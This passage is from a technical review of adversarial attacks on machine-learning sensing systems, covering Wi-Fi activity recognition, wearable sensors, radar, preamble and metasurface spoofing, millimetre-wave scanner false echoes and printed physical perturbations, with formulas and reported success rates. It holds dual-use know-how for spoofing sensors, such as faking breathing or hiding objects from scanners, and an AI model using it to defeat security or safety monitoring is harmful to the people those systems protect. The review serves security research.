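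On CSI-Bench, though, the goals can't easily explain the whole gap. The dataset has five people, so each window has only four wrong identities, and the attack covered them all by trying up to five targets. If reaching any one of the four counted as a success, the attack was effectively untargeted. If Gopalakrishnan and Hailes instead scored each pairing of a window and a target separately, the attack reached some wrong identity in at most 4 × 1.4%, or 5.6%, of the windows, which is still less than a tenth of the rate for activities.

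A more likely reason is that the identification windows lie further from the models' decision boundaries. On clean CSI-Bench data, the networks all scored at least 99.7% on identification, while the weakest scored 76.5% on activities. A wide margin is desirable if it comes from the way people move, but it could also come from a shortcut. The CSI-Bench recordings cover five environments and five people. If each person's windows came mostly from one place, a network could identify the person from the building's multipath. A small perturbation would be unlikely to mask such a strong pattern, but the model would fail when the person was in another building.

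The attack on identities may also have been weak. A universal perturbation succeeded on 5.5% of the CSI-Bench identification windows at −10 dB, about four times the rate of perturbations computed for each window. Either success was defined differently for the two attacks, or the targeted search missed perturbations that would have worked.

### What the radio constraints remove

In half of their runs, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes pass the perturbation through a chain of filters each time the search updates it, so that it resembles the changes in a real indoor channel.

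The chain starts with correlation across frequencies. Because the routes in a room differ only slightly in length, the channel changes gradually from one frequency to the next. A matrix C describes how closely frequencies i and j should move together:

Cᵢⱼ = exp(−(2πτ · |fᵢ − fⱼ|)²)

Here τ is the delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the waves from different routes arrive. The software replaces the perturbation at each frequency with a weighted sum over all frequencies, using C for the weights. With a delay spread of 50 nanoseconds, the weight is 0.91 for frequencies 1 MHz apart and 0.08 for frequencies 5 MHz apart. A spike at one frequency spreads into a hump several megahertz wide, and a pattern that alternates between neighbouring frequencies mostly cancels out.

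The software also smooths the values over time, because people and objects move at limited speeds and the channel they shape can't jump from one packet to the next. It replaces each value with an average of its neighbours in time, weighted by a bell curve, which removes abrupt flickers.

Antennas a few centimetres apart also receive similar mixtures of waves. To give the perturbation the same similarity, the software measures the covariance R between the antennas in the clean recording, factorizes it as R = LLᴴ (where Lᴴ is the conjugate transpose of L), and multiplies the vector of perturbation values at the antennas by L. If those values were independent before this step, they are now correlated in the same way as the real signals.

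The white-box and transfer attacks also mildly penalize perturbed windows whose overall statistics differ from those of clean windows. Finally, if the perturbation exceeds the energy budget, the software scales it down.

These filters cut the white-box attack success rate on activity recognition, averaged over all four budgets, from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench and from 53.5% to 27.1% on NTU-Fi. The success rate of universal perturbations also fell, from 72.3% to 20.5% on CSI-Bench and from 59.1% to 30.3% on NTU-Fi. The constrained search also takes longer. Against BiLSTM on CSI-Bench activities, the time per window rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, while success fell from 98.4% to 30.3%.

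The antenna filter can't have caused the drop on CSI-Bench, because those recordings have a single antenna channel and the filter only rescales them. Smoothing across frequency and time must have caused most of it. This fits the perturbations Gopalakrishnan and Hailes plotted, where the energy was concentrated in narrow groups of frequencies at particular moments when no constraints were applied. Much of the success of the unconstrained attacks depended on detail finer than a room's radio channel would carry.

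The 19.3% figure comes from perturbations constrained to approximate a radio channel. Nobody tested them over the air, so the figure should not be read as the success rate of a real attack. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call a comparison with real wireless attacks an important next step. A real transmitter would face obstacles that the filters leave out, including gain control and timing, but it could exceed the −5 dB limit if nobody was checking.

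The filters may also make the search less effective. They blur the perturbation at every update, even when it is already acceptable, whereas a true projection would leave it unchanged. Over 100 steps, this repeated blurring partly undoes the search's progress. A search designed to produce smooth perturbations might find better ones.

The identification results are another hint that the searches were imperfect. On CSI-Bench, white-box success on identification rose from 2.2% without constraints to 5.4% with them. A perfect search would do at least as well without the constraints, because every constrained perturbation also fits within the unconstrained energy budget.

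### Why another Wi-Fi study found 95.6%

*Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 97.0% for white-box attacks and 95.6% for black-box attacks. These attacks also edit the model's input directly. The white-box rate is close to the benchmark's worst cases, such as 98.4% for BiLSTM. The black-box rate is puzzling because it is several times higher than any rate the benchmark's transfer attacks achieved.

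In the main white-box test, the model recognized 276 sign-language signs, and the perturbation was 33 dB below the signal. The one-step method succeeded on 61.4% of windows, three steps of PGD on 89.5%, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest decision boundary, on 91.2%. Random noise of the same energy did not make recognition worse. With slightly more energy, a targeted attack on a six-gesture model made it classify 78.8% of windows as "draw O".

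For the black-box attack, Yin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which signs the model recognizes and records them elsewhere. The attacker trains a substitute model on these recordings and uses it to compute a universal perturbation. A perturbation computed from laboratory recordings succeeded on 94.8% of windows against a model trained in a home, and one computed from home recordings succeeded on 89.0% against a model trained in the laboratory. They also tested all 16 pairings of four substitute and victim architectures, with the substitute trained in the home and the victim in the laboratory. Success rates ranged from 67% to 100% and averaged 89.4%.

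These perturbations were 17 or 18 dB below the signal, with 30 to 40 times the energy of those in the main white-box test. This level lies between the benchmark's −20 and −10 dB budgets, at which transfer attacks on activities succeeded only 2% to 13% of the time. But the two studies measure the signal differently. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes first subtract each frequency's average amplitude, whereas Yin and colleagues compute the ratio on CSI amplitudes, and a sample waveform they plot stays between roughly 0.4 and 1.0. Suppose such a waveform averages 0.7 and typically varies by 0.15. A perturbation with 2% of the waveform's total energy would then have 46% of the energy of the variation, which is the part of the signal that carries the gesture. On the benchmark's scale, the perturbation would be about 3 dB below the signal, which is larger than the largest budget allows.

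Transfer also depends on the kind of perturbation. A perturbation computed for a single window can exploit quirks of the substitute model near that window, which another model is unlikely to share. A universal perturbation has to work on many windows, so it tends to rely less on such quirks. The benchmark's transfer attacks used only single-window perturbations.

The sign-language model was also easier to attack. An attack succeeded if the model gave any of 275 wrong answers, compared with any of four or five in the benchmark. The model had only about 16 training examples of each sign in the laboratory and eight in the home, so many signs probably lie close to a decision boundary. The attacker's networks also resembled the victim's. All four were convolutional, and three were variants of one design, while the benchmark used convolutional networks, an MLP, a BiLSTM and a transformer.

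Yin and colleagues attribute the transfer to features that each sign keeps in every environment. Their own check gives this limited support. The home-trained model recognized only 9% of the laboratory signs, which is about 25 times better than guessing but leaves little shared knowledge for an attack to exploit. Based on the design differences, I think energy and task difficulty are more likely explanations, though no experiment has separated them.

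In a harder version of the attack, the eavesdropper doesn't know which gestures the model recognizes. Yin and colleagues took recordings from a different receiver in the room, sorted them into groups of similar signals, and trained the substitute to predict the group numbers. The universal perturbations succeeded on 80% of windows on average. But random noise succeeded on 40%, which again suggests that the perturbation budget was large for this model.

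### Worn motion sensors: transfer between people, positions and datasets

A wristband's data depend on who wears it and where, so an attacker with a substitute model faces differences in the data that have little to do with the network. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, made an early attempt to measure the effect of these differences. They used three public collections of accelerometer recordings, cut the recordings into 2.56-second windows and scaled the values to between −1 and 1.

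The researchers first tested whether attacks transfer between types of model. They calculated 45 statistical features from each window of sensor data, attacked a neural network that used these features, and passed the altered features to five other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and logistic regression. Multi-step attacks meant to cause any wrong answer succeeded 79% to 90% of the time on two of the datasets. They succeeded 52% to 83% of the time on the third, which volunteers recorded during their daily routines. The attack could change every feature by 0.5, a quarter of the full range, and nothing ensured that any real movement would produce the altered features.

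Carlini and Wagner's attack produces examples that only just cross the original network's decision boundary. It fooled that network almost every time but often failed on the other models. Its success rate against support vector machines, for example, was between 3% and 8%.

For the other comparisons, Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked convolutional networks that read the raw accelerations. When they trained the substitute on half of the people and the target on the rest, untargeted attacks still transferred well and targeted attacks failed. The results for body positions were less regular:

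| Substitute's sensor | Target's sensor | Untargeted success | Targeted success ("sitting") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Left ankle | 0–40% | almost 0% |
| Right wrist | Chest | up to more than 90% | up to 80% |
| Left ankle | Right wrist | up to 98% | 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that attacks transfer better between sensors that sit close together. The targeted results fit this idea, but the 98% result from ankle to wrist does not. The evidence is also weak because it covers only three sensor pairs, each tested in one direction.

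Their scores are also hard to compare with other studies. They count an untargeted attack as successful if the model gives any label other than the true one. The ankle model labelled only 19% of unmodified chest windows correctly, so by that definition the success rate should have been about 81% before any attack. The published range of 0% to 40% must leave out many windows that the model already got wrong.

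Attacks transferred least well between datasets, and their success depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Attacks computed on data from waist-worn smartphones succeeded on at most 40% of windows against a model from another collection, and no targeted attack succeeded. Attacks computed on the daily-routine recordings succeeded on up to 82.5% of windows against the smartphone model. Both maximum rates required changes of up to 0.9, nearly half of the full range. With changes of up to 0.1, the rates were below 0.2% for the smartphone attacks and at most 25% for the daily-routine attacks.

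More recently, *TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause of poor transfer between models that recognize actions from skeletons, which are sequences of joint positions. It found that these models' loss changes much more sharply with the input than image classifiers' loss does, so a perturbation that exploits a steep region in one model seldom meets a similar region in another. The same mechanism might explain the weak transfer between Wi-Fi models, but that would need a separate test.

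### Radar and the frames where nothing happens

Data from moments when the person is doing nothing can also change a radar model's output. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) showed this with six hand gestures from nine people. The radar produces a sequence of frames, each a map of distance against speed. The networks take 50 frames at a time, so the software pads shorter gestures with copies of a median frame calculated from the whole dataset.

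The first attacks altered the whole sequence and aimed for a chosen wrong gesture. White-box attacks with many small steps succeeded every time. If the attacker knew the architecture but trained the substitute network on data from other people, success fell to 79% for a small network and 35% for a larger one. If both the architecture and the people differed, it fell to between 19% and 30%. These rates are well above the benchmark's success rates for targeted transfer attacks on Wi-Fi, but the radar networks recognized only about 67% to 74% of clean test gestures, so many gestures probably lay close to a decision boundary.

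In the padding attack, Ozbulak and colleagues changed only the padding frames and left the gesture itself intact. Each step of the search follows the gradient toward the chosen gesture but changes only the three padding frames altered least so far, which spreads out the perturbation. Without this rule, the search concentrated on a few frames and didn't reliably change the model's answer. The attacker can compute the pattern in advance and reuse it.

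White-box padding attacks succeeded 84% of the time on the small network and 74% on the larger one, and black-box versions succeeded between 25% and 68% of the time. The padding attack did better than the multi-step attack on the whole sequence in four of the six black-box comparisons, although it used larger perturbations. It had little or no effect on long gestures such as drumming, which often fill all 50 frames and leave no padding to change.

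The networks don't normally rely on these frames. When Ozbulak and colleagues replaced single frames with the median frame, the score for the correct gesture changed most for frames containing the movement. Carlini and Wagner's attack also put most of its perturbation in those movement frames. Frames that normally have almost no influence can still determine the prediction when an attacker controls them, so a map of the frames a model normally relies on is a poor guide to which ones need protection.

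The padding attack as tested requires access to the data and could not be carried out by radio, because software inserts the padding after the radar has finished measuring. A live detector that cuts a continuous stream into windows is different, since the frames before and after a gesture are real measurements. Loupa and colleagues (2025), in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, altered the radio waveform instead of the stored data. This changed the spectrograms at the receiver and cut a convolutional network's accuracy to below 10%.

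## Attacks sent through the air against Wi-Fi and radar sensing

To attack a sensing model by radio, an attacker has to get the computed perturbation into the receiver's measurement. Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) say that most security research on wireless activity recognition had left out this physical step. Loupa and colleagues carried it out by making the reflections from a moving person show a false pattern of speeds.

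Sending an attack through the air is difficult because the room alters the attacker's signal, and the attacker usually can't observe what reaches the receiver. The attacker also doesn't know when the model's window begins, and a separate transmitter runs on its own clock. If the receiver has several antennas, one transmission changes the measurement at all of them.

An attack also has to keep the Wi-Fi connection working, or people will notice. *IS WARS*, an attack from 2021, distorted the CSI with interference from protocols that share the airwaves with Wi-Fi, such as ZigBee and Bluetooth. In *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that signals injected into the channel can also corrupt the data in the packets. They and several other teams instead change the preamble, the opening part of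 a packet, which carries no user data.

### What a changed preamble does

The preamble contains the pilot symbols that the receiver uses to measure the channel. At frequency k, the transmitter sends a known symbol sₖ, the channel multiplies it by hₖ, and the receiver gets hₖsₖ plus some noise. The receiver then divides by the sₖ it expected. If the transmitter sends γₖsₖ instead, the receiver still divides by sₖ, and its estimate becomes

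ĥₖ = hₖγₖsₖ / sₖ = γₖhₖ

The receiver can't determine from this packet alone whether the room or the transmitter introduced the factor γₖ. The transmitter can scale the estimate without information about the channel, and the change always arrives with its packet.

Li and colleagues checked the formula with two software-defined radios, which let researchers program the signal processing. At one frequency, the normal CSI amplitude was 1.19. Factors of 0.5, 2 and 3 changed it to 0.65, 2.35 and 3.59, close to the predicted 0.60, 2.39 and 3.58.

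Scaling gives an attacker less freedom than editing stored data. Each factor applies equally to every receiving antenna, so the attacker can't strengthen the estimate at one antenna and weaken it at another. Software can also easily remove a constant factor by dividing each frequency by its average over the window. To get past this step, an attack on activity recognition has to vary the factors from packet to packet, which makes timing important again.

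The receiver also uses its channel estimate to decode the data that follows. If the transmitter scales a data symbol uₖ by the same factor, the two changes cancel:

hₖγₖuₖ / (γₖhₖ) = uₖ

The message arrives intact, but if the transmitter changes only the preamble, the receiver decodes the data with a wrong estimate, and larger changes cause more errors.

### FooLoc: faking a device's location

*Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents FooLoc, an attack that scales both the preamble and the data. The target is an access point that estimates a device's location from the CSI of its packets, for example to admit only devices inside a building. The attacker tries to make their own device appear to be somewhere else.

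In FooLoc, the attacker knows the location model but can't see the channel state information (CSI) that the access point measures. As a substitute, the attacker can measure CSI from the beacons that the access point broadcasts, since radio waves follow much the same routes in both directions.

FooLoc then searches for one set of factors that works on all the measurements from the attacker's position, which makes the attack tolerate noise. Every factor lies between 0.85 and 1.15, and the search penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring frequencies. The attack doesn't need precise timing because the model evaluates each CSI measurement separately. Dividing the measurements by their average over time would not protect this model, because it would also remove the steady differences between frequencies that reveal the location.

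In a corridor, the researchers attacked two models by sending the altered packets over the air, and moved the estimated location away from the true one more than 99% of the time. When they aimed for a chosen spot 1.8 metres away, the estimate landed within 30 centimetres of it 65.7% of the time for one model and 77.5% for the other. In a test on recorded data from a meeting room, with a looser limit of 75 centimetres, the rates were 74.1% and 71.8%. The attack therefore still worked over the air.

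FooLoc did worse when Xiao and colleagues computed its factors on one model and used them against the other. It still matched or beat random factors that were allowed three times the range.

### A malicious router against activity recognition

Li and colleagues attacked activity recognition and user identification systems, using recordings of 35 volunteers in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony. Their attacker controls the transmitter, for instance by installing malicious firmware on a router. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to find factors that make recordings of many different activities look like one chosen activity. During the search, they mixed in variations recorded in empty rooms so that the factors would still work despite noise and changes in the channel.

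The over-the-air attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen activity 90.47% of the time and the chosen person 83.83% of the time. Without the attack, these rates were about 1% or lower.

The attacker in these tests had a copy of the model. In black-box tests, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from about 98% to 66% when the target model had the same architecture but different training data, and to 49% when it was a convolutional network with fewer layers. The rate was 27% against an LSTM network and 20% against a transformer, barely above the 18% that Li and colleagues give for guessing. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's benchmark showed similarly weak transfer on stored data.

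Packet loss rose from 14.24% to 16.23%, which Li and colleagues regard as unnoticeable. The same increase might be noticeable on a link that loses fewer packets to begin with.

### GRAW: perturbations as protection from sensing

Sometimes the people a sensing model observes want to defeat it. Researchers in Karlsruhe identified 197 people with almost 100% accuracy from unencrypted feedback sent by Wi-Fi devices, according to New Atlas' *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*. The people didn't need to carry a device, so switching off their phones would not have prevented this.

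For this reason, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) launch the attack from the router in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*. Their system, GRAW, alters the router's preambles so that a spying device on the network can't recognize what people are doing. It doesn't protect against a device that measures packets from another transmitter.

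The router has no information about the spying device's model, its sampling rate or when the model's input window starts. Li and colleagues argued that a preamble attack needs no synchronization because the altered symbols travel inside the packet. Kim and colleagues object that the earlier attack still required knowing the length and timing of the model's window. A pattern spread over many packets can start in the middle of a window even though each altered symbol stays inside its packet.

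GRAW does the computationally intensive steps in advance. It trains a substitute model on labelled recordings of activities, then uses the model's gradients to compute a perturbation for each complete recording. A live router can't compute perturbations this way because it would need data from the part of the activity that hasn't happened yet.

A second network, the generator, therefore learns to imitate these perturbations from only the five most recent CSI measurements, which cover about a tenth of a second. A third network learns to distinguish the generator's perturbations from the originals, and the generator learns to fool it. This method, generative adversarial imitation learning, worked better in a new environment than training the generator to copy each example directly. In one test, the substitute's training data came from a setting with no direct path between transmitter and receiver,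 while the target's setting had one. Direct copying needed twice the perturbation amplitude for the same effect.

The generator proposes a separate change for each receiving antenna, which one preamble can't deliver. GRAW chooses the closest change it can achieve:

b = x(h · a) / ‖h‖²

Here x is the original symbol, b is the change to it, h lists the channels to the antennas and a lists the desired changes in their CSI. Suppose two antennas have equal channels. If the desired changes are +0.2 at one and 0 at the other, both get +0.1. If they are +0.2 and −0.2, the best choice is to leave the symbol unchanged. In tests on recorded channels, this restriction caused a loss of less than 2 dB compared with a hypothetical router that could send each antenna its own preamble.

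Finally, GRAW scales each perturbation by the average size of those already sent, which keeps the overall ratio near a chosen level. The generator receives only a short stretch of past data, so it spreads the perturbation fairly evenly over time. The even spread helps against an unknown model because whichever part of the activity the model uses will contain some perturbation. It also avoids large spikes that would make packets unreadable. The calculation takes 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between updates.

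### What GRAW achieved

Kim and colleagues tested GRAW on recordings from five environments against seven models, including recurrent networks, convolutional networks, a transformer and a random forest (an older method that combines many decision trees). With enough power, GRAW reduced every model's accuracy to that of random guessing.

They also ran the attack live on software-defined radios with two antennas each. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −4 dB, the attack success rate was over 50%, and 99.7% of packets arrived. At −3 dB, 96.3% of packets arrived. At −2 dB, the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

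Success rate here means the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack removes. For example, a 50% success rate cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%. That is still more than twice as accurate as guessing among five activities, so a person at this setting has only partial privacy.

The delivery rate was high because an occasional bad channel estimate ruined most of one packet and left the others untouched. At −4 dB, about 3 bits in 10,000 were wrong. If these errors had been spread evenly, only about 9% of the 8,000-bit packets would have arrived without an error.

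"Zero-knowledge" in the paper's title refers to knowledge of the spying device. GRAW still needs labelled recordings of the activities it is meant to hide. Users have to switch it on when they want protection, and Kim and colleagues recommend using it only when necessary because strong perturbations noticeably degrade the connection.

The privacy tool could also cause a household's fall detector to miss a real fall if the detector used the same router's packets. Against one model, a perturbation at −3 dB reduced accuracy on falls almost to zero but affected accuracy on running much less. Kim and colleagues leave disrupting only unwanted sensing to future work.

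### How large is −4 dB?

Kim and colleagues define their ratio as the perturbation's average amplitude divided by the preamble's, but they don't say how they convert it to decibels. The usual formula for amplitudes is 20 times the base-10 logarithm, which makes −4 dB equal to 63%. If they used 10 times the logarithm, −4 dB would be 40%.

Xiao and colleagues explicitly use the first formula, so FooLoc's −18 dB means 12.6%. They measure the change in the CSI rather than the preamble, but the two change in the same proportion. The table uses the first formula throughout.

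| Attack | Ratio | Share of the signal's amplitude | What the attacker knows about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (limit during the search) | −26 dB | 5% | The model |
| FooLoc | about −18 dB | 12.6% | The model |
| GRAW, over 50% success | −4 dB | 63% | Neither the model nor its timing |
| GRAW, accuracy of guessing | −2 dB | 79% | Neither the model nor its timing |

GRAW's perturbation at −4 dB thus has about five times the amplitude and 25 times the energy of FooLoc's. Even if Kim and colleagues used the other formula, its amplitude is about three times FooLoc's. The attacks have different goals, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the GRAW attacker's lack of knowledge.

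A 63% change is large. If a frequency has an average amplitude of 20 units and varies by 2 as a person moves, GRAW changes it by around 12.6 units, about six times the variation the model uses. Even random noise this large might do considerable damage, but none of the five attacks that Kim and colleagues compare with GRAW is plain random noise. The design does seem to matter, though, because on one dataset GRAW reached 80% success with 11 dB less than the next best attack sent through preambles.

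A large perturbation is less of a problem when it is used for privacy than when an intruder uses it, because the router's owner knows about it and only needs the connection to keep working.

### Replaying an event with a metasurface

A preamble attack requires control of a transmitter. An attacker with a metasurface, a panel of small reflectors that electronics can switch, can leave both the transmitter and the receiver alone. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used a panel of 256 reflectors measuring 36 by 25 centimetres. Each reflector either returns a wave unchanged or inverts it. The panel adds a third term to the channel:

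H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c)

The first term is the steady part of the channel, and the second is the part that a moving person changes. The last term is the sum of the waves that travel via the reflectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1. The list of switch settings is c.

In an empty, still room, H_event is zero. The attacker records a real event, such as someone walking, then looks for panel settings that make H_meta match the recorded H_event at each moment. When the panel runs through these settings at the original speed, the receiver measures nearly the same channel as if someone were walking there. Kortz and colleagues call the result a "physical deepfake".

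The 256 switches allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations, too many to try, so Kortz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the channel from the settings, then used its gradient to find settings that reproduce the recording. Training the network from scratch took about 30,000 measurements. After the antennas' positions changed slightly, a pretrained network needed fewer than 1,000 new measurements.

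*The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025) describes an earlier, simpler attack, RISiren, in which a panel alternates between two states to imitate the frequency shifts that a moving body causes. Kortz and colleagues found that this reproduces the intended shifts but leaves abrupt rectangular jumps in the raw channel, which natural movement doesn't produce. Their own replay followed the recording in both the frequency shifts and the raw channel.

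### How the attacker learns what the panel does

To choose the settings, the attacker has to know how they affect the victim's measurement. Kortz and colleagues studied five ways to find out:

| Attacker | Source of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the transmitter, which can measure the same channel as the victim | Closely reproduced recordings of walking, clapping and sitting down in the laboratory |
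| Eavesdropper | Reads the unencrypted feedback that Wi-Fi devices exchange | Faked breathing for three published methods |
| Replica builder | Rebuilds the victim's set-up in another room | 34% of replays recognized as the intended activity |
| Owner of a hidden antenna | Places an antenna at the mirror image of the victim's position | 58% recognized as the intended activity |
| Object cloner | Measures an object's reflections, then puts the panel in its place | Imitated three objects more closely than they resembled one another |

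The breathing test used a recording of a person who took 10.0 breaths a minute. The three methods estimated 10.5, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute from the genuine recording, and 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 from the replay. Kortz and colleagues had not tailored the replay to any of the methods. A monitor that relied on these methods could report normal breathing when nobody was there.

The activity test used two ordinary ESP32 Wi-Fi boards and a classifier with five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier recognized 92% of the victim's genuine recordings. When Kortz and colleagues shuffled the time order of the replays, recognition fell to about 20%, which shows that the classifier was responding to the imitated movement and not just to the strength of the disturbance.

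The replica scored lower largely because of its recordings. The classifier recognized only 46.7% of the genuine activities the attacker recorded with the replica, so even a flawless replay would probably have scored about the same. With the hidden antenna, the classifier recognized 90.7% of the attacker's recordings but 58% of the replays, so the panel's imprecision caused most of the loss in that case.

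### Why a perfect classifier would not help

An adversarial example exploits a mistake in the model, so a model without that mistake would still give the right answer. A physical deepfake gives the receiver the measurement of a different event. If it copies the signal of a person walking accurately enough, even a perfect classifier will output "walking", because a real person walking would have produced the same data. Adversarial training can't solve this problem, since the model has made no mistake for the training to correct.

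The replays in the activity test were not very accurate. With the hidden antenna, the average error was 14.5 dB below the channel's energy, or about 3.5% of it. The channel's energy includes the steady signal from the direct route and the walls, so if a person's movement accounts for 10% of the total, the error has about a third of the movement's energy. Kortz and colleagues report that the errors varied from packet to packet and hid slow activities such as sitting down. A better classifier might therefore have detected many of these replays.

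The attack is also better suited to faking an event than to hiding one. To hide a real fall, the panel would have to produce a signal exactly opposite to the reflections from the man's body as he fell, and no earlier recording could supply that signal. Kortz and colleagues tested only fake events, in rooms where nothing else moved.

### False echoes in radar images

An attacker can also try to add false echoes to a radar's measurements. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) studied this attack on the kind of imaging that airports use to find objects under clothing. Their scanner moves an antenna across a 25-centimetre square and records echoes at 31,250 positions, which software combines into an image.

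The measurements are

y = Hα + y_atk + v

where α is how strongly each point of the scene reflects, H describes how the waves travel, y_atk is the attacker's signal and v is noise. The false echo is a copy of the scanner's chirp, shifted in frequency so that it seems to come from the right distance. For each antenna position, the attacker chooses a strength and phase, written w, that minimize

‖α̂(w) − α_target‖² + λ‖w‖²

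The first term brings the reconstructed image α̂ closer to the image the attacker wants, and the second limits the transmitted power. To hide an object, the attacker aims for a blank image, and the false echoes largely cancel the real ones.

Dorje and colleagues tested five classical and five deep learning reconstruction methods. The table shows the average attack power as a multiple of the scanner's power, followed by a score for how similar the reconstructed image is to the one the attacker wanted. A score of 1 means the images are identical.

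| Reconstruction method | Hide the object: power / similarity | Replace it with another: power / similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.23 / 0.85 | 0.38 / 0.95 |
| Deep learning | 4.6 / 0.57 | 1.5 / 0.83 |

The attacks on deep-learning methods needed more power than those on classical methods and were still less effective. When Dorje and colleagues limited the attack to a tenth of the scanner's power, it hid objects well from three of the five classical methods but from none of the deep-learning ones.

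This result may not apply to deep learning in general. Hiding an object from one deep-learning method took 12.5 times the scanner's power, and without that method the average falls from 4.6 to 2.6. Three of the five networks also worked only on simulated data, so the two groups were not tested under quite the same conditions. Attacking the networks took less power when the attacker wanted a different object instead of a blank image, while attacking the classical methods took more. Perhaps the networks had learned to produce images of objects, which made it harder to force an empty one.

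As with the metasurface, the attack on the classical methods works by falsifying the measurement. These methods use no training data, so their weakness can't come from fragile patterns in it. The simplest one is a fixed linear formula that turns any set of echoes into an image.

Dorje and colleagues recorded real scanner and attack signals with two radar sensors, then simulated the attacks. They did not carry out the complete attack by radio because cheap radar hardware can't keep the two devices synchronized well enough. Even recording a usable attack signal often took many attempts. They also assume the attacker knows the scanner's position and timing throughout the scan, as well as the echoes it receives. They suggest that someone could learn much of this by buying the same model of scanner.

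### Access and equipment

| Attack | What the attacker has to control or reach | What the attacker needs in advance | Equipment in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| FooLoc | The attacker's own Wi-Fi device | The location model and CSI from the attacker's position | Programmable research radios |
| Li and colleagues | The transmitter, such as a router | A copy of the model, or a similar one, and CSI recordings | Software-defined radios |
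| GRAW | The router | Labelled recordings of activities | Software-defined radios |
| Physical deepfake | A place for the panel near the sensing devices | A recording of the event and knowledge of the panel's effect | A 256-reflector panel, with ordinary Wi-Fi devices as victims in several tests |
| False radar echoes | A transmitter near the scanner | Details of the scanner and its signals | Two radar sensors and a simulation |

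Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the preamble attack in a firmware update, including one for open-source router software such as OpenWRT. But Kim and colleagues write that ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't let software change the preamble, and that OpenWRT doesn't provide this access either. All three preamble attacks ran on research hardware, so none shows that a hacked home router could do the same. Kim and colleagues expect manufacturers to build GRAW into their products, which is plausible for a privacy feature but wouldn't help an intruder.

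The metasurface works with unmodified Wi-Fi devices, and its design is open source. But its effect weakens with distance, so the attacker has to place a panel somewhat smaller than a sheet of A3 paper near the devices unnoticed. The attacker also has to calibrate the panel for the room as it is at the time. If someone later moves one of the devices or walks through the room, the settings no longer fit, and the attacker can correct them only if they can still observe the channel.

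## Attacks on cameras and microphones through printed patterns, signs and sound

A camera records whatever is in front of it, so an attacker can mislead a vision model with a printed pattern and needs no radio equipment. A loudspeaker is enough to attack a microphone. However, the attacker cannot control exactly what input the model receives. The camera on a passing car captures a printed pattern from changing distances and angles, in whatever light is available, and a microphone records a played sound mixed with its echoes.

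### Why a printed perturbation fades

A perturbation computed for one image works because the change at each pixel fits the model's gradient there. Printing the image and photographing it disturbs this fit. Printers can't reproduce every colour, cameras add noise, and different lighting shifts all the recorded values. A new angle moves the pattern onto other pixels. From far away, several printed dots fall on one pixel and the camera records their average, so a fine pattern of light and dark dots cancels out.

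In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that they still misled a classifier. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the phone faced the page almost squarely. Kurakin's team measured how much a transformation weakens an attack by its "destruction rate", which *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes as the share of adversarial images that the model no longer misclassifies after the transformation. Other teams found that even minor transformations often undid standard perturbations. Some researchers concluded that physical attacks were not a threat, according to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019).

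### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues put the changing conditions inside the optimization, a method they call expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, brightness changes and camera noise, and looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes

Eₜ[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

Here y* is the label the attacker wants, t is one transformation, and E is the average over all of them. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes that difference. At each step, the program draws a new batch of transformations, calculates the gradient through each one and uses the average gradient to update the altered image.

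Suppose an attacker shows a linear model a pattern of two neighbouring dots, which change the brightness by a and b, each between −1 and +1. Close up, the camera resolves both dots, and the score for the wrong label rises by 4a − b. From far away, both pixels record the average of the two dots, so the score rises by 1.5(a + b). An attacker who considers only the close view picks a = +1 and b = −1, which raises the score by 5 close up but doesn't change it from far away. An attacker who maximises the average rise over the two views, 2.75a + 0.25b, picks a = b = +1, which raises the score by 3 at either distance. If the score must rise by 2 for the model to choose the wrong label, the first pattern works only close up, while the second works at both distances.

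The second pattern is weaker in the close view because it has to work in both views. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that working across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation.

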